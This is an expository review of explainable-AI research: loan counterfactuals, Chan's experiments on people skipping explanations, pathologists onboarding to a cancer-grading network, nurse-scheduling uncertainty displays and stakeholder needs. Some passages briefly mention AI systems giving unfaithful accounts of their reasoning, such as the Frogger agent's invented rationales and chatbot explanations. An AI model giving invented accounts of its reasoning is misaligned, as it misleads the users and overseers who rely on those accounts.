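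**Method.** Feature importance would answer the officer's question literally, perhaps by showing that the applicant started the job recently and wants a large loan for the income. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a paper on IBM's XAI toolkit, answer a loan officer's "why" with similar past applicants and their repayment records. That would help an officer who wants to judge the risk by comparison. This officer needs to know what to offer, so the team chooses a counterfactual. Without limits, the algorithm might report that the applicant would pass after six years in the same job, so the team lets it vary only the loan amount and the repayment period. The estimate falls to 18% for a loan of $10,000 and 14% for $8,000.

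The screen displays "At $8,000 over three years, the estimated risk is 14%, below the limit of 15%," and a second line with a warning that the software cannot access data on loans from other lenders.

The team could ask officers whether they like the display, but their answers may be inconclusive. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) collected comments from people who made loan decisions with several types of explanation. Six found counterfactuals helpful and easy to read, and six found them unclear or hard to trust. People were also evenly split on rules, 12 to 12.

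The applicant might take the $8,000 and borrow the other $4,000 elsewhere, which would lower the score but not the real risk. The bank can't rule this out from its old records, because they show how people repaid the loans they got, not how they would have repaid smaller ones. So the bank randomly gives half its officers the display, records how often they open it, and tracks the loans. Suppose these officers make 300 reduced loans to applicants like this one. If the model is right, about 42 (14%) will default. If 66 do, the rate is still 22%, and the display has only helped officers get applicants under the limit.

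### What users asked while they worked

The bank's questions had come from algorithms and designers, so Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues in Berlin compared them with what users say while they work. For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), they watched 12 art historians use an image-search system that finds visually similar works in museum collections. Each historian spent about 25 minutes searching for material for their own research and thinking aloud, and the researchers did not prompt them to ask for explanations. Three of the researchers then matched the transcripts against the bank's 49 questions and discussed every disagreement.

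They added 11 questions. Some concerned the results, such as which museum a picture came from and how many pictures the system could recommend. The historians also wondered why the system had shown certain images before they had done anything, whether it was learning from their behavior, and who was responsible for it. Two new questions formed a new category for the user interface, one about what the system allows and the other about what a particular control does.

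Much of the gap is probably due to the type of product. IBM's designers worked mainly on tools that give a prediction or recommendation to someone making a decision, and people have different questions about a search engine. When Liao and colleagues tried their procedure on crime-analysis software whose users configure their own models, they found new categories there too.

The interface questions are harder to interpret. If a historian asks what a button does, the designer may only need to label it better. Sipos and colleagues reply that users need this information to work with the AI, whether or not an algorithm can supply it. That is true, but calling it "explanation" stretches the term again, this time to cover what an ordinary manual contains. The question about who is responsible for the system is more informative, because it came up often and no account of the model would answer it.

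The study also found that some of the bank's questions were hard to tell apart. The researchers often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", and they found terms such as "top rules" unclear. If three specialists need long discussions to distinguish the questions, a busy product team that sets priorities by counting questions in each category may get unreliable results. Sipos and colleagues wrote a definition and an example for every question, but had not yet checked whether other people understood them.

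### Whether people look at what they ask for

Researchers can ask users directly or watch them work, instead of relying on designers to speak for them. But they would still be assuming that people's questions show what they need. Someone may ask for an explanation in an interview and then ignore it at work, or fail to ask for one that would help.

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied this choice in an experiment with real loans. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and considered two unemployed people who each wanted to borrow $10,000. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people took part online. Rand also reports that the AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both.

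About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. The two figures may not describe the same people, because Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), was to let only about a quarter of participants choose whether to see the prediction. Some people probably skipped the explanation to finish sooner, as paid participants in online studies often do.

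Haste does not explain the effect of pay, however. Some participants earned more if the borrower repaid, while the others' pay did not depend on repayment. Those who could earn more were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. In a version that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than the others. When Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference almost disappeared.

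When the explanation showed that the AI had penalized non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation. Those with money at stake apparently avoided the explanation because it might have given them a reason to do something that would cost them money. The stakes were small, though. *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, gives the bonus as $1.00 for repayment, compared with a fixed 50 cents for the other group. Working loan officers have more money at stake, but they also have to consider their supervisors and anti-discrimination law, so the experiment cannot show how often they would avoid explanations.

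A low viewing rate could therefore mean that the explanation answers nobody's question, or that it answers one the user would rather not raise. In the lending case, the rejected borrower has the strongest interest in the answer but never sees the screen. A team that interviewed only loan officers might easily leave the explanation out.

Chan's second experiment removed fairness as a factor and tested whether people recognize a useful explanation. Participants had to predict whether a borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had rated the loan high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and participants could pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional course.

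This news should make the explanation more valuable, because only the explanation can show whether the gap caused the rating. If it did, the participant now knows that the AI has misread the gap and can discount the rating. Otherwise, the participant should still take the rating seriously. Yet the price people were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers took them through the reasoning.

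People may also pay for an explanation out of curiosity or to feel in control, as Chan (2025) points out in *Value of AI Explanations*, the registration for this experiment. Perhaps the news about the course satisfied some of their curiosity. But the rise after guidance suggests that many had not seen how the two pieces of information were related.

This is a more basic problem for the question-driven method than avoidance, because these participants had no motive to look away. They knew something the AI did not, but did not ask for the explanation that would have let them use that knowledge. An interviewer who asks in general terms what people want to know could miss the same need. It might work better to take users through a specific case in which the AI is wrong and ask what would have helped them notice, although nobody in these studies tried it.

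The right amount of detail in an explanation also depends on whether the system performs as expected. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) set up a fictitious dating site for 227 single people in the United States. (This Liao is Mengqi, not Vera, who led the question-bank work.) According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the site told everyone that it normally found five "Top Picks", then delivered two, five or ten. Participants got a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none. The detailed explanation increased trust and people's sense of understanding when the site delivered more or fewer picks than promised. When it delivered exactly five, the concise version worked better.

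This fits the IBM designers' report that "why" questions follow surprises, and extends it to pleasant surprises. It also suggests that a single interview may catch users at the wrong moment. But each of the nine experimental groups had only about 25 people, and the researchers fixed the site's results in advance, then measured how people felt about it. The higher trust was not evidence of better judgment, since the number of picks depended only on a person's group.

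Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, offer a theory that could connect these findings, borrowed from the psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People decide whether to seek information by guessing whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. Because they guess badly, they sometimes seek too much. A user might keep asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the forecast will help prevent it, when the outcome is beyond anyone's control. At other times they seek too little, and skip the section on a financial plan's assumptions because it would worry them.

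Chan's loan officers fit the second pattern, and the participants who undervalued the explanation misjudged its usefulness. But Beretta and Rinzivillo present no data of their own, and their theory can explain almost any behavior after the fact because it has three motives that can each be distorted by one or two biases. To test it, researchers would have to predict, before offering explanations, which ones people will skip.

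Beretta and Rinzivillo advise designers to consider what users will want to know, as well as what they should know. Considering what users want is sensible for an assistant that interrupts its user with a justification at every step. In the lending experiment, however, it would be a reason to drop the explanation that exposed discrimination, since the people with a stake in the loan were the least keen to see it. A bank that wants that explanation read would do better to show it to every officer by default, or to send it to a reviewer whose pay does not depend on the loan.

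## Interviews with experts before they rely on an AI

The designers who worked with IBM's question bank noticed that users asked about training data mostly when starting to use a system. HCI researchers call this stage onboarding, and also use the word for what people learn about an AI system before they use it. Doctors need some of this information early because they may disagree with the AI on the first morning, when they have no experience with it.

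In *Hello AI*, a study done at Google, Cai, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) examined onboarding with 21 pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. They interviewed the pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Pathologists sort this cancer into five grade groups by how aggressive it is, and they often disagree about a sample's group.

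The pathologists wanted to know far more than the reasons for particular predictions. They asked about the AI's strengths and limitations, both overall and on the kinds of tissue that people find hard, and what information it used, such as whether it had the patient's history. They wanted to know its "point of view", meaning whose diagnoses it had learned from and whether it graded strictly or leniently. They also asked what its makers had optimized it for, since a network tuned to miss very few tumors will raise more false alarms.

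### Why a reason for one prediction is not enough

These are global facts, which hold for the AI as a whole. A pathologist needs them even when the AI explains each prediction. Suppose, for example, that a pathologist thinks grade groups 1 and 2 are equally likely. Two AIs are available, and each is right on 75% of such cases, but one is strict and the other lenient.

| | Strict AI | Lenient AI |
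|---|---|---|
| Recognizes a true group 2 | 90% | 60% |
| Recognizes a true group 1 | 60% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Chance that the cancer is group 2 when the AI chooses group 2 | 69% | 86% |
| Chance that the cancer is group 1 when the AI chooses group 1 | 86% | 69% |

A verdict of group 2 is much stronger evidence from the lenient AI than from the strict one. The pathologist could not learn this from overall accuracy or from an explanation of the one case, because both AIs might highlight the same glands as their reason. The pathologist could work it out from experience, but only after many cases with a known answer.

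The pathologist can use global facts about the AI to decide how much weight to give it in general, but not to tell whether it has misread the slide on the screen.

### An unusual colleague

The pathologists in *Hello AI* compared all this with what they know about the colleagues they ask for a second opinion, including which standards a colleague follows and how those fit with their own habits. In rehabilitation, *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (Lee, Choo and Thilarajah, 2024) asked 12 health professionals and four students how they come to trust a colleague. The participants described working together repeatedly, learning each other's roles and goals, and seeing whether the other person does good work.

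The comparison with a colleague explains why people want to know an AI's background, but it can mislead them about the AI's mistakes. A pathologist who grades difficult slides well will rarely make an absurd error on an easy one. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, a follow-up by Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), reports that Google's network sometimes split a single gland in two and marked one half as cancer, which no pathologist would do. A doctor who judges the network as they would a colleague might dismiss it after one such error, even if it is usually reliable.

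People can also question a colleague. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues interviewed 16 people for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), all of whom work in medicine, law, journalism or public services, or study AI in those fields. One legal expert pointed out that a defense attorney can cross-examine an expert witness who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but cannot cross-examine a risk score. Doctors are used to discussing hard cases back and forth, but most decision tools give only one recommendation. Participants were more positive about chatbots because users can question them. However, a chatbot's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, as with the invented reasons for the Frogger agent's moves.

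The participants in the study by Lee and colleagues wanted a trial period to get to know the AI as they would a coworker. They also wanted its developers to keep updating it with feedback and new data. These wishes conflict, because retraining could make a strict AI lenient and leave users with an outdated understanding of it. Some participants asked for regular audits after the trial, which would help if the auditors also told users what had changed.

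### How writing the manual changed the product

After *Hello AI*, the Google team wrote a slide deck to introduce pathologists to the tool, which overlays its predictions on a digital image of the tissue. Cai and colleagues report that the team could not at first answer many of the pathologists' questions.

In the interviews, pathologists had asked when they should rely on the AI. Standard accuracy measures did not help, because the pathologists did not know how often they themselves went wrong on the same kinds of case. They wanted figures that started from their own first impression. For example, if they thought a case was group 2, they wanted to know how likely they were to be grading too high, and how likely the AI was to be doing so. The engineers had begun comparing the network with general pathologists, and found that it was considerably better at telling group 1 from group 2. The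 team therefore advised pathologists who are unsure between the two groups to consider the AI's suggestion carefully when it chooses group 1, to avoid grading too high. The team could write this advice only after measuring where pathologists were weak.

The pathologists also asked how the AI handled crushed tissue and other difficult samples. The team did not know, because its labels recorded only the grade of the cancer. Experts' time is expensive, so the team did not label these kinds of tissue until the network's accuracy stopped improving. The team added the labels to find out where the network went wrong, but they also allowed it to answer the pathologists' question.

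Other questions showed that the network's objective did not match its users' needs. Pathologists were far more concerned about missed tumors than false alarms, since they could check a false alarm but might never look at tissue that the AI had passed over. The team adjusted the network to miss fewer tumors and collected more examples of tissue that pathologists find tricky.

The team had to work to get even simple facts. Knowledge of the network's odd errors was scattered among the engineers, so the team had to gather it. When the team tried its list of onboarding questions on another project, an engineer described the model's inputs as "images and metadata". The team reworded the question to ask which inputs a doctor would normally consider that the model did not have, and the engineer explained that it had no information about how the disease had progressed over time.

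Cai and colleagues call the slides a "boundary object", meaning something that helps groups with different expertise work together. They recommend drafting such materials before building the model, which seems sensible because a draft is much easier to change than a trained network. But by their own account, the slides were only one reason for the changes. The engineers were already comparing the network with pathologists, and they added the new labels mainly to improve its accuracy. The pathologists' questions seem to have had the most influence when answering them also improved the model.

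In a later trial, 20 pathologists read the slides and then graded biopsies with and without the AI over eight weeks, with a short reminder each week. With the AI they worked faster and agreed more often with specialists in this type of cancer. Everyone had read the slides, so the trial cannot separate their effect from the AI's. Of the 17 pathologists who completed a survey afterwards, nine mentioned the advice about groups 1 and 2.

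| | Accuracy without the AI | Accuracy with the AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled the advice | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Did not recall it | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and do not conclude that the advice caused the difference. More attentive pathologists might remember the slides and also make better use of the AI. Alternatively, pathologists may have remembered the advice because the AI had helped them with several hard cases.

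### Which needs recur

Lee and colleagues gave participants a tutorial on an AI that assesses the exercises of people recovering from a stroke. It judges whether a patient completes the full range of motion, moves smoothly, and compensates with another part of the body, such as the shoulder. The tutorial included a standard accuracy score for each judgment, ranging from 77% to 82%, but most participants could not say what score would be good enough. They wanted to know how often therapists agree with each other, how much time the tool would save and whether patients would do better. One thought that 70% to 80% might be enough if a therapist made the final assessment, but wanted at least 95% from an AI working alone.

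Lee and colleagues concluded that participants had understood the general idea of the system, but this did not enable them to predict its judgments reliably. When the researchers showed the 16 participants a new patient's measurements and asked them to predict the AI's three yes-or-no judgments, they got 29 out of 48 right. Random guessing would get 24 right on average.

The participants thought that examples of similar patients would be the most useful kind of explanation during onboarding, partly because examples show what the AI classifies as "compensation". So explanations of single cases can also teach people how the AI behaves in general, if they see enough cases.

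Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians mainly wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. This matters because doctors can easily use a model for the wrong purpose. Mingels and colleagues cite a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after treatment. When another group used it to guide the choice of the first treatment, its recommendations were inadequate.

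The clinicians also had trouble with the usual measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. The clinicians wanted to know how many false alarms and missed cases to expect at the score where a doctor would begin treatment, which the AUC does not show.

Some AI experts wanted the software to refuse predictions for patients outside the model's scope, but several clinicians preferred to decide for themselves. One clinician pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 70. This is a fair point, but the doctor still would not know how the model behaves on patients unlike those it was trained on.

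The same broad questions came up in all three studies, though each profession asked them in its own way.

| | Pathologists grading cancer | Therapists assessing exercises | Dutch clinicians using prediction tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is it? | Does it grade too high less often than I do? | Does it agree with therapists as well as they agree with each other? | How many false alarms and missed cases will it produce? |
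| What did it learn from? | Who graded the slides? | Did the patients vary in age, sex and severity of stroke? | Whom did the data include and exclude? |
| Where does it fail? | Crushed tissue, unusual tumor patterns | Borderline cases, another person in the camera's view | Patients outside its scope |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lee and colleagues built their tutorial partly on the recommendations in *Hello AI*, and Mingels and colleagues showed participants three existing formats for documenting a model. Several clinicians stressed the balance of patient types in the data only after they saw it in one of these formats. Still, the clinicians had already brought up where the data came from, and the therapists came up with the trial period and the audits themselves.

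The AI experts in the Dutch study wanted doctors to see how uncertain each prediction was. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea for nurse scheduling in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. With help from an experienced shift planner, they built a prototype that forecasts how much care a hospital ward's patients will need and how many staff will be absent, then suggests changes to the shift plan.

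Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses tried several versions. One had a shaded band around the forecast, wider on less certain days, and a button that opened an explanation of the band. Participants were very good at finding the days that needed action, but when asked for the days with the most or least certain forecasts, they averaged between 0.28 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 when the band appeared. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but these participants often could not tell which forecasts those were.

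The prototype also gave short reasons for its suggestions, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants accepted 4.5 of six suggestions with reasons and 4.4 without. Eye tracking showed that, when given reasons, participants spent a larger share of their time on the advice and a smaller share on the shift plan. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan. But they counted the accepted suggestions without judging their quality, so participants may have checked less than they should have.

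### Whether this information improves decisions

Researchers have mostly used simpler tasks to test how such information affects decisions. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues asked 272 people online to guess whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants had ten practice cases first, and learned after each guess whether it was right. The AI was right 80% of the time. Different groups of participants saw different information.

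| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction, with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| The prediction, with the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

The researchers estimated the AI's accuracy for similar people by training a second model, a decision tree, on the AI's right and wrong answers. The tree sorts people into groups and records how often the AI was right in each.

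Telling people the overall accuracy made almost no difference, which fits the doctors' complaint that they could not use such figures. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they beat the AI alone by at most about one case in 40. The researchers recruited the no-AI group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so part of the difference could come from who took part.

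The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases, which the researchers had chosen so that the added figure was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing a low figure for similar people reduced participants' odds of following the wrong prediction by about 45%, while a misleadingly high one nearly doubled them. The AI's confidence also reduced the odds when it was low, and nearly tripled them when it was misleadingly high. So this information reduces over-reliance on mistakes that the AI can flag, but increases it on the rest.

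These participants had to work out for themselves how to use the figures. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues taught people explicit rules instead, much like Google's advice on groups 1 and 2. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers had asked participants to describe where an AI did well or badly, and only half did so correctly. The new method finds and writes the rules automatically.

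The researchers first record how people decide a set of cases without the AI, and when they rely on the AI if it is available. An algorithm then searches for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer errors if they changed how they rely on the AI. The gain from a rule for a group is the number of errors people make there now, minus the number they would make by following the rule. If people make 15 errors on 50 pictures of roads at night because they trust the AI too much, and would make eight if they ignored it, the rule "ignore the AI at night" has a gain of seven. The algorithm keeps a group if the gain is large enough, the group is neither too small nor too big, and the same advice is right for most of its cases. A language model then describes the group in words, and improves the description by comparing cases inside and outside the group.

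Learning the rules raised people's accuracy at spotting traffic lights in noisy pictures by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. Onboarding had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and showing them the recommendations without any teaching made their performance worse. This may be because people can see at a glance that a picture is dark or blurred, while an AI's errors on exam questions may not follow a pattern people can recognize.

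The method could save a lot of effort if it can be made to work more widely. MIT News notes that experts usually write onboarding materials for one specific use, which makes them hard to scale up. But the method needs many cases with known answers and records of people's decisions on them, and a hospital would probably have to collect these again whenever the AI changed substantially.

Neither experiment tests the *Hello AI* list directly. Researchers could do so by giving the slides to a random half of a group of pathologists, letting all of them use the same AI, and counting how often each half accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

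### What a small number of interviews can show

A small sample can be enough to discover common needs. If one pathologist in five has a particular need, the chance that 21 randomly chosen pathologists include nobody with it is 0.8 to the power of 21, or less than 1%. With eight clinicians, as in the Dutch study, the chance is 17%, and for a need that only one clinician in ten has, it is 43%. Mingels and colleagues had set the number at eight in advance because clinicians have little time, so they did not keep interviewing until no new needs came up.

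Small samples are much worse for measuring how common something is. Nine of the 17 pathologists in Google's survey recalled the advice, but even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 31% to 74%. Interviews also miss needs that people cannot put into words. Mingels and colleagues added AI experts to their study partly because many of the clinicians did not know enough about AI to describe all their needs.

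The participants were not a random sample, either. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, and 18 did not take part, eight of them for lack of time. Those who did often described themselves as intrigued by AI, but many doubted that they or their coworkers would have time to read about a model. The clinicians most likely to skip onboarding materials are probably also the most likely to decline interviews about them.

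## How explanation needs differ by role and expertise

The doctors in these interviews all had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice, but other people need explanations of the same system for other purposes. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, lists five groups and their aims. The right-hand column below adds what each group might ask after a bank's model rejects a loan application.

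| Group | Aim | Possible question about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Debug or improve the model | Did it learn a chance pattern from the training data? |
| Managers | Judge what the system can do and whether it follows the rules | Can we defend using it? |
| People who decide with its help | Know how far to trust it | Should I question this refusal? |
| Auditors and regulators | Check that it is legal, fair and safe | Does it refuse some groups more often than others? |
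| People subject to the decision | Contest it or get a different result | Was it my age, and what can I do about it? |

### Explanations inside companies

When companies first used XAI methods, the explanations went mainly to developers. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organizations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They give eight examples of systems that came with explanations, none of which explained a decision to the person it was about. The explanations were for engineers in five of the examples, and for loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators in the other three.

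Companies had practical reasons not to show explanations to customers. The explanations often contradicted experts in the field, partly because the models had picked up meaningless correlations. Such explanations help engineers find errors but are awkward to show customers. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others might have let outsiders reconstruct private training data. Executives wanted explanations because the company's AI principles called for them, and sometimes providing them became a formality.

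These interviews date from about 2019, so they describe early practice. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) describes a follow-up workshop that brought in policymakers to discuss how explanations could reach people outside the companies. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023) still cited earlier findings that only developers benefited. In the 2026 survey by Smith and colleagues, builders of generative AI were happier with current transparency than users were, which suggests that the gap has not closed.

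People within a company have to agree on what counts as a good enough explanation. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that much of this work was negotiation. They distinguish the "builders" of a model from its "consumers", who use the output, and from "breakers", the domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for flaws in it. Before building anything, one data scientist in finance would ask business staff which variables should matter. In heavily regulated industries, builders and auditors sometimes wrote a paper together justifying every input.

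The negotiation also helped the builders. The same data scientist said that once the auditors and lawyers trusted his team, they gave it a freer choice of models. That may be reasonable if the auditors had learned how to check the models, but people can also trust their colleagues instead of checking. A designer in the study warned that when enough people in a company vouch for an AI, the others tend to go along. Seventeen of the 22 participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so most of what Hong and colleagues report about auditors and customers is the builders' view of them.

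People's needs also change during a project. Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when?*, interviewed 30 employees of one large technology company in 2019 about software for analyzing text. While building a model, developers wanted to know in detail how it worked internally. One had made a tool to find which part of a language model linked "he" with doctors and "she" with nurses, so that he could remove it.

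Once teams had a prototype to show, clients asked what data the model had learned from and whether it complied with privacy law. One team began by showing medical experts diagrams and equations, but gave up on these after a few weeks and used examples instead. After launch, clients mostly wanted explanations when something surprised them, such as a list of leading cancer researchers that left out names they expected. They also wanted to know whether they could do anything about the factors the model identified.

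The audience for an explanation can change over time. At one financial firm, data scientists looked after the model at first, but the job later passed to IT staff with little experience of AI. An explanation that suited the data scientists would probably have been no use to the IT staff.

### Where the wants conflict

Some of these differences are easy to handle. A product manager told Dhanorkar and colleagues that business users found a LIME chart confusing because its percentages did not add up to the model's confidence, and that they asked for a short text instead. The company can give them the text and keep the chart for the engineers.

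Different needs are harder to reconcile when an explanation helps one person at another's expense. In Hong and colleagues' interviews, a data scientist in banking said that sales representatives were often more curious than customers about why the bank had refused a loan. The representatives wanted explanations that would help them turn refusals into approvals. But the bank's auditors have to make sure the model is sound, and they would have reason to worry if sales staff learned which details to adjust to get an application approved.

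Dhanorkar and colleagues heard about two more conflicts. In one, developers had to tell clients enough to use a model properly without revealing how the company had built it. In the other, a project used posts on a workplace forum to predict how engaged employees were, and showing a manager which features drove a prediction could also reveal who had written the posts. Somebody has to decide whose interest comes first in such conflicts, so giving each group a separate screen does not resolve them.

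### What bird-watchers wanted from an app

People who share a role can still differ in what they know. Ehsan and colleagues found that people with and without a background in AI saw the same explanations differently. This prompted Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, to look for such differences among users of a real product, the phone app Merlin, which identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Their 20 participants ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who did not know the app used AI to people who develop AI systems.

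In a survey based on the XAI question bank, the participants were curious about nearly everything. But in interviews, half said they would not go far out of their way to find out more. Those who would were mostly AI developers and very keen birders. A few of the developers would have contacted the makers of the Merlin app or experimented with its data. One participant preferred not to know how the app worked, so as not to "ruin the mystique."

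Background mattered much less for questions about using the app. Everyone wanted information that would help them get better results, such as the app's confidence level, when it tended to fail, or which part of a recording contained which bird.

Kim and colleagues then showed them four types of explanation for three real identifications. One identification was correct, one was a mistake a person might make, and one was a mistake no person would make. The explanations were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to Merlin's model.

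| Explanation | What it showed | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | The regions of the photo that mattered most | Opinions differed most; many said that it just highlighted the whole bird |
| Examples | Similar photos from the training data | Easy to understand, but gave no hint of which features mattered |
| Concepts | Features such as "long beak", each with a number | Popular, though the numbers put some people off |
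| Prototypes | Boxes around parts of the bird, matched to similar parts in other photos | The favorite of 14 of the 20 |

People liked concept and prototype explanations because birders identify birds by their parts and teach each other that way. Kim and colleagues link the dislike of numbers to a lack of AI knowledge, but one of the four people who found the numbers off-putting worked with AI every day.

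Most participants hoped the explanations would teach them to become better birders. Some also wanted to help the AI because they wanted the right answer. One already gave the app side-on photos and increased the contrast when the light was poor. These participants wanted explanations to tell them how to take a better picture next time, and some complained that heatmaps and examples didn't show them how.

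Three participants with a strong background in AI wanted to help improve the app. For example, if the app drew a box around part of a tree, a user could tap the box to report that it was not part of the bird. One of the three pointed out that an app that teaches people to identify birds would get better data from them. The same participant also recognized that a convincing explanation might persuade someone to confirm a mistaken identification, which could then end up in the app's data.

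This is a reason to be cautious about the preference for prototypes. People liked them partly because they resembled a birder's reasoning, but they could be as unfaithful as the Frogger rationales. Two participants who knew about XAI questioned whether other formats were faithful. An explanation that sounds like an expert may also be the hardest to doubt when the app is wrong. The study could not test this because no model had produced the explanations, and misidentifying a wren is much less serious than misreading a biopsy.

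### Separating knowledge from goals

A list of stakeholder groups would label all 20 of these people "end users". *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that such labels are too coarse. A doctor and a patient, for instance, are both "consumers" of a diagnosis but need different explanations of it. Ranking people from novice to expert is not much better, because it ignores what they have learned from experience. Suresh and colleagues instead describe what a person knows separately from what the person is trying to do.

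"Beyond Expertise and Roles" divides knowledge into three kinds. Formal knowledge is theory learned by studying, instrumental knowledge is knowing how to use the tools, and personal knowledge comes from a person's own life and values. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting, called the "milieu". For example, a borrower who grew up in a neighborhood where banks would not lend has personal knowledge of the milieu.

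One framework sorts explanation needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, such as improving the model, complying with regulations, acting on its output or contesting a decision. The bottom level has immediate tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. The same task can serve different objectives. For example, an auditor checking compliance and a rejected applicant contesting a decision may both need to find out whether a model discriminates.

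Suppose two recruiters at a hospital use software that scores applicants for nursing jobs and recommends interviewing anyone who scores 50 or more. One recruiter worked as a nurse for 12 years and knows no statistics. The other used to be a data analyst and has never worked on a ward. An applicant scores 38, and the software reports that a three-year gap in her employment lowered her score by 15 points.

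The former nurse notices that the applicant took a refresher course, and she can judge for herself whether three years away from nursing matters. The former analyst reads the chart easily but doesn't know how such a gap affects a nurse's skills, so he would need to see how the hospital's earlier nursing hires with similar gaps had performed.

A month later, the hospital asks both of them whether the software is unfair to women. The software has recommended 50% of the men (100 of 200) and 40% of the women (320 of 800). They now need an explanation of that difference, which the reasons for one applicant's score will not provide.

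| | To decide whether to interview the applicant | To check whether the software is unfair to women |
|---|---|---|
| Former nurse | The effect of the gap on the score | The two percentages, with a plain account of how much of the difference comes from employment gaps |
| Former data analyst | The same, plus the record of nurses hired after similar gaps | All the scores, so that he can remove the effect of gaps and recalculate |

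A single screen designed for "recruiters" would probably fail to meet at least two of these needs. Similarly, participants in the Merlin study all wanted to identify a bird and wanted similar information, but they disagreed about the form that information should take.

However, the framework does not specify which explanation a team should choose. Nine combinations of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 cases, and most people have several kinds of knowledge at once. Suresh and colleagues tested the framework by classifying the people and needs in 58 papers. It covered nearly all of them, which shows that its categories are broad, but not that teams who use them produce better explanations. The researchers deliberately left out one aim they found in the papers, persuading the user, because it belongs to the company and not to the person receiving the explanation.

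### People subject to the decision

In the same 58 papers, researchers paid little attention to the people whom an AI judges. Debugging or improving a model came up in 21 papers and justifying an action in 21, with some overlap. Only seven discussed contesting a decision, and six discussed finding out how a system uses one's data. Most of these cited the law to argue that people have such needs but did not develop ways to meet them.

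Three years later, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, found that nobody had yet studied these people's needs in depth. They interviewed 24 people from a job agency and an apartment complex whose residents were mostly retirees. Each participant considered either an algorithm that predicts a person's chances of finding work or a health-monitoring wristband for older people, and decided whether to adopt it. Participants could ask a researcher anything for 15 minutes, then for another 15 with the XAI question bank in front of them.

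Participants who thought the system was risky asked why anyone wanted to use it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. Asking why is a question about the institution's intentions, which supports Ehsan and Riedl's argument for looking beyond the model. The answers made participants more confident in their decisions, but some found it hard to judge how much they had understood. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that the explanations worked.

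These participants were voting on a system that might affect them. Someone who has already received a decision may have a more specific question. In a scenario from *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a bank refuses a 67-year-old woman a loan, and she asks its chatbot why. She wants to know whether the reason was her age, her retirement or something else.

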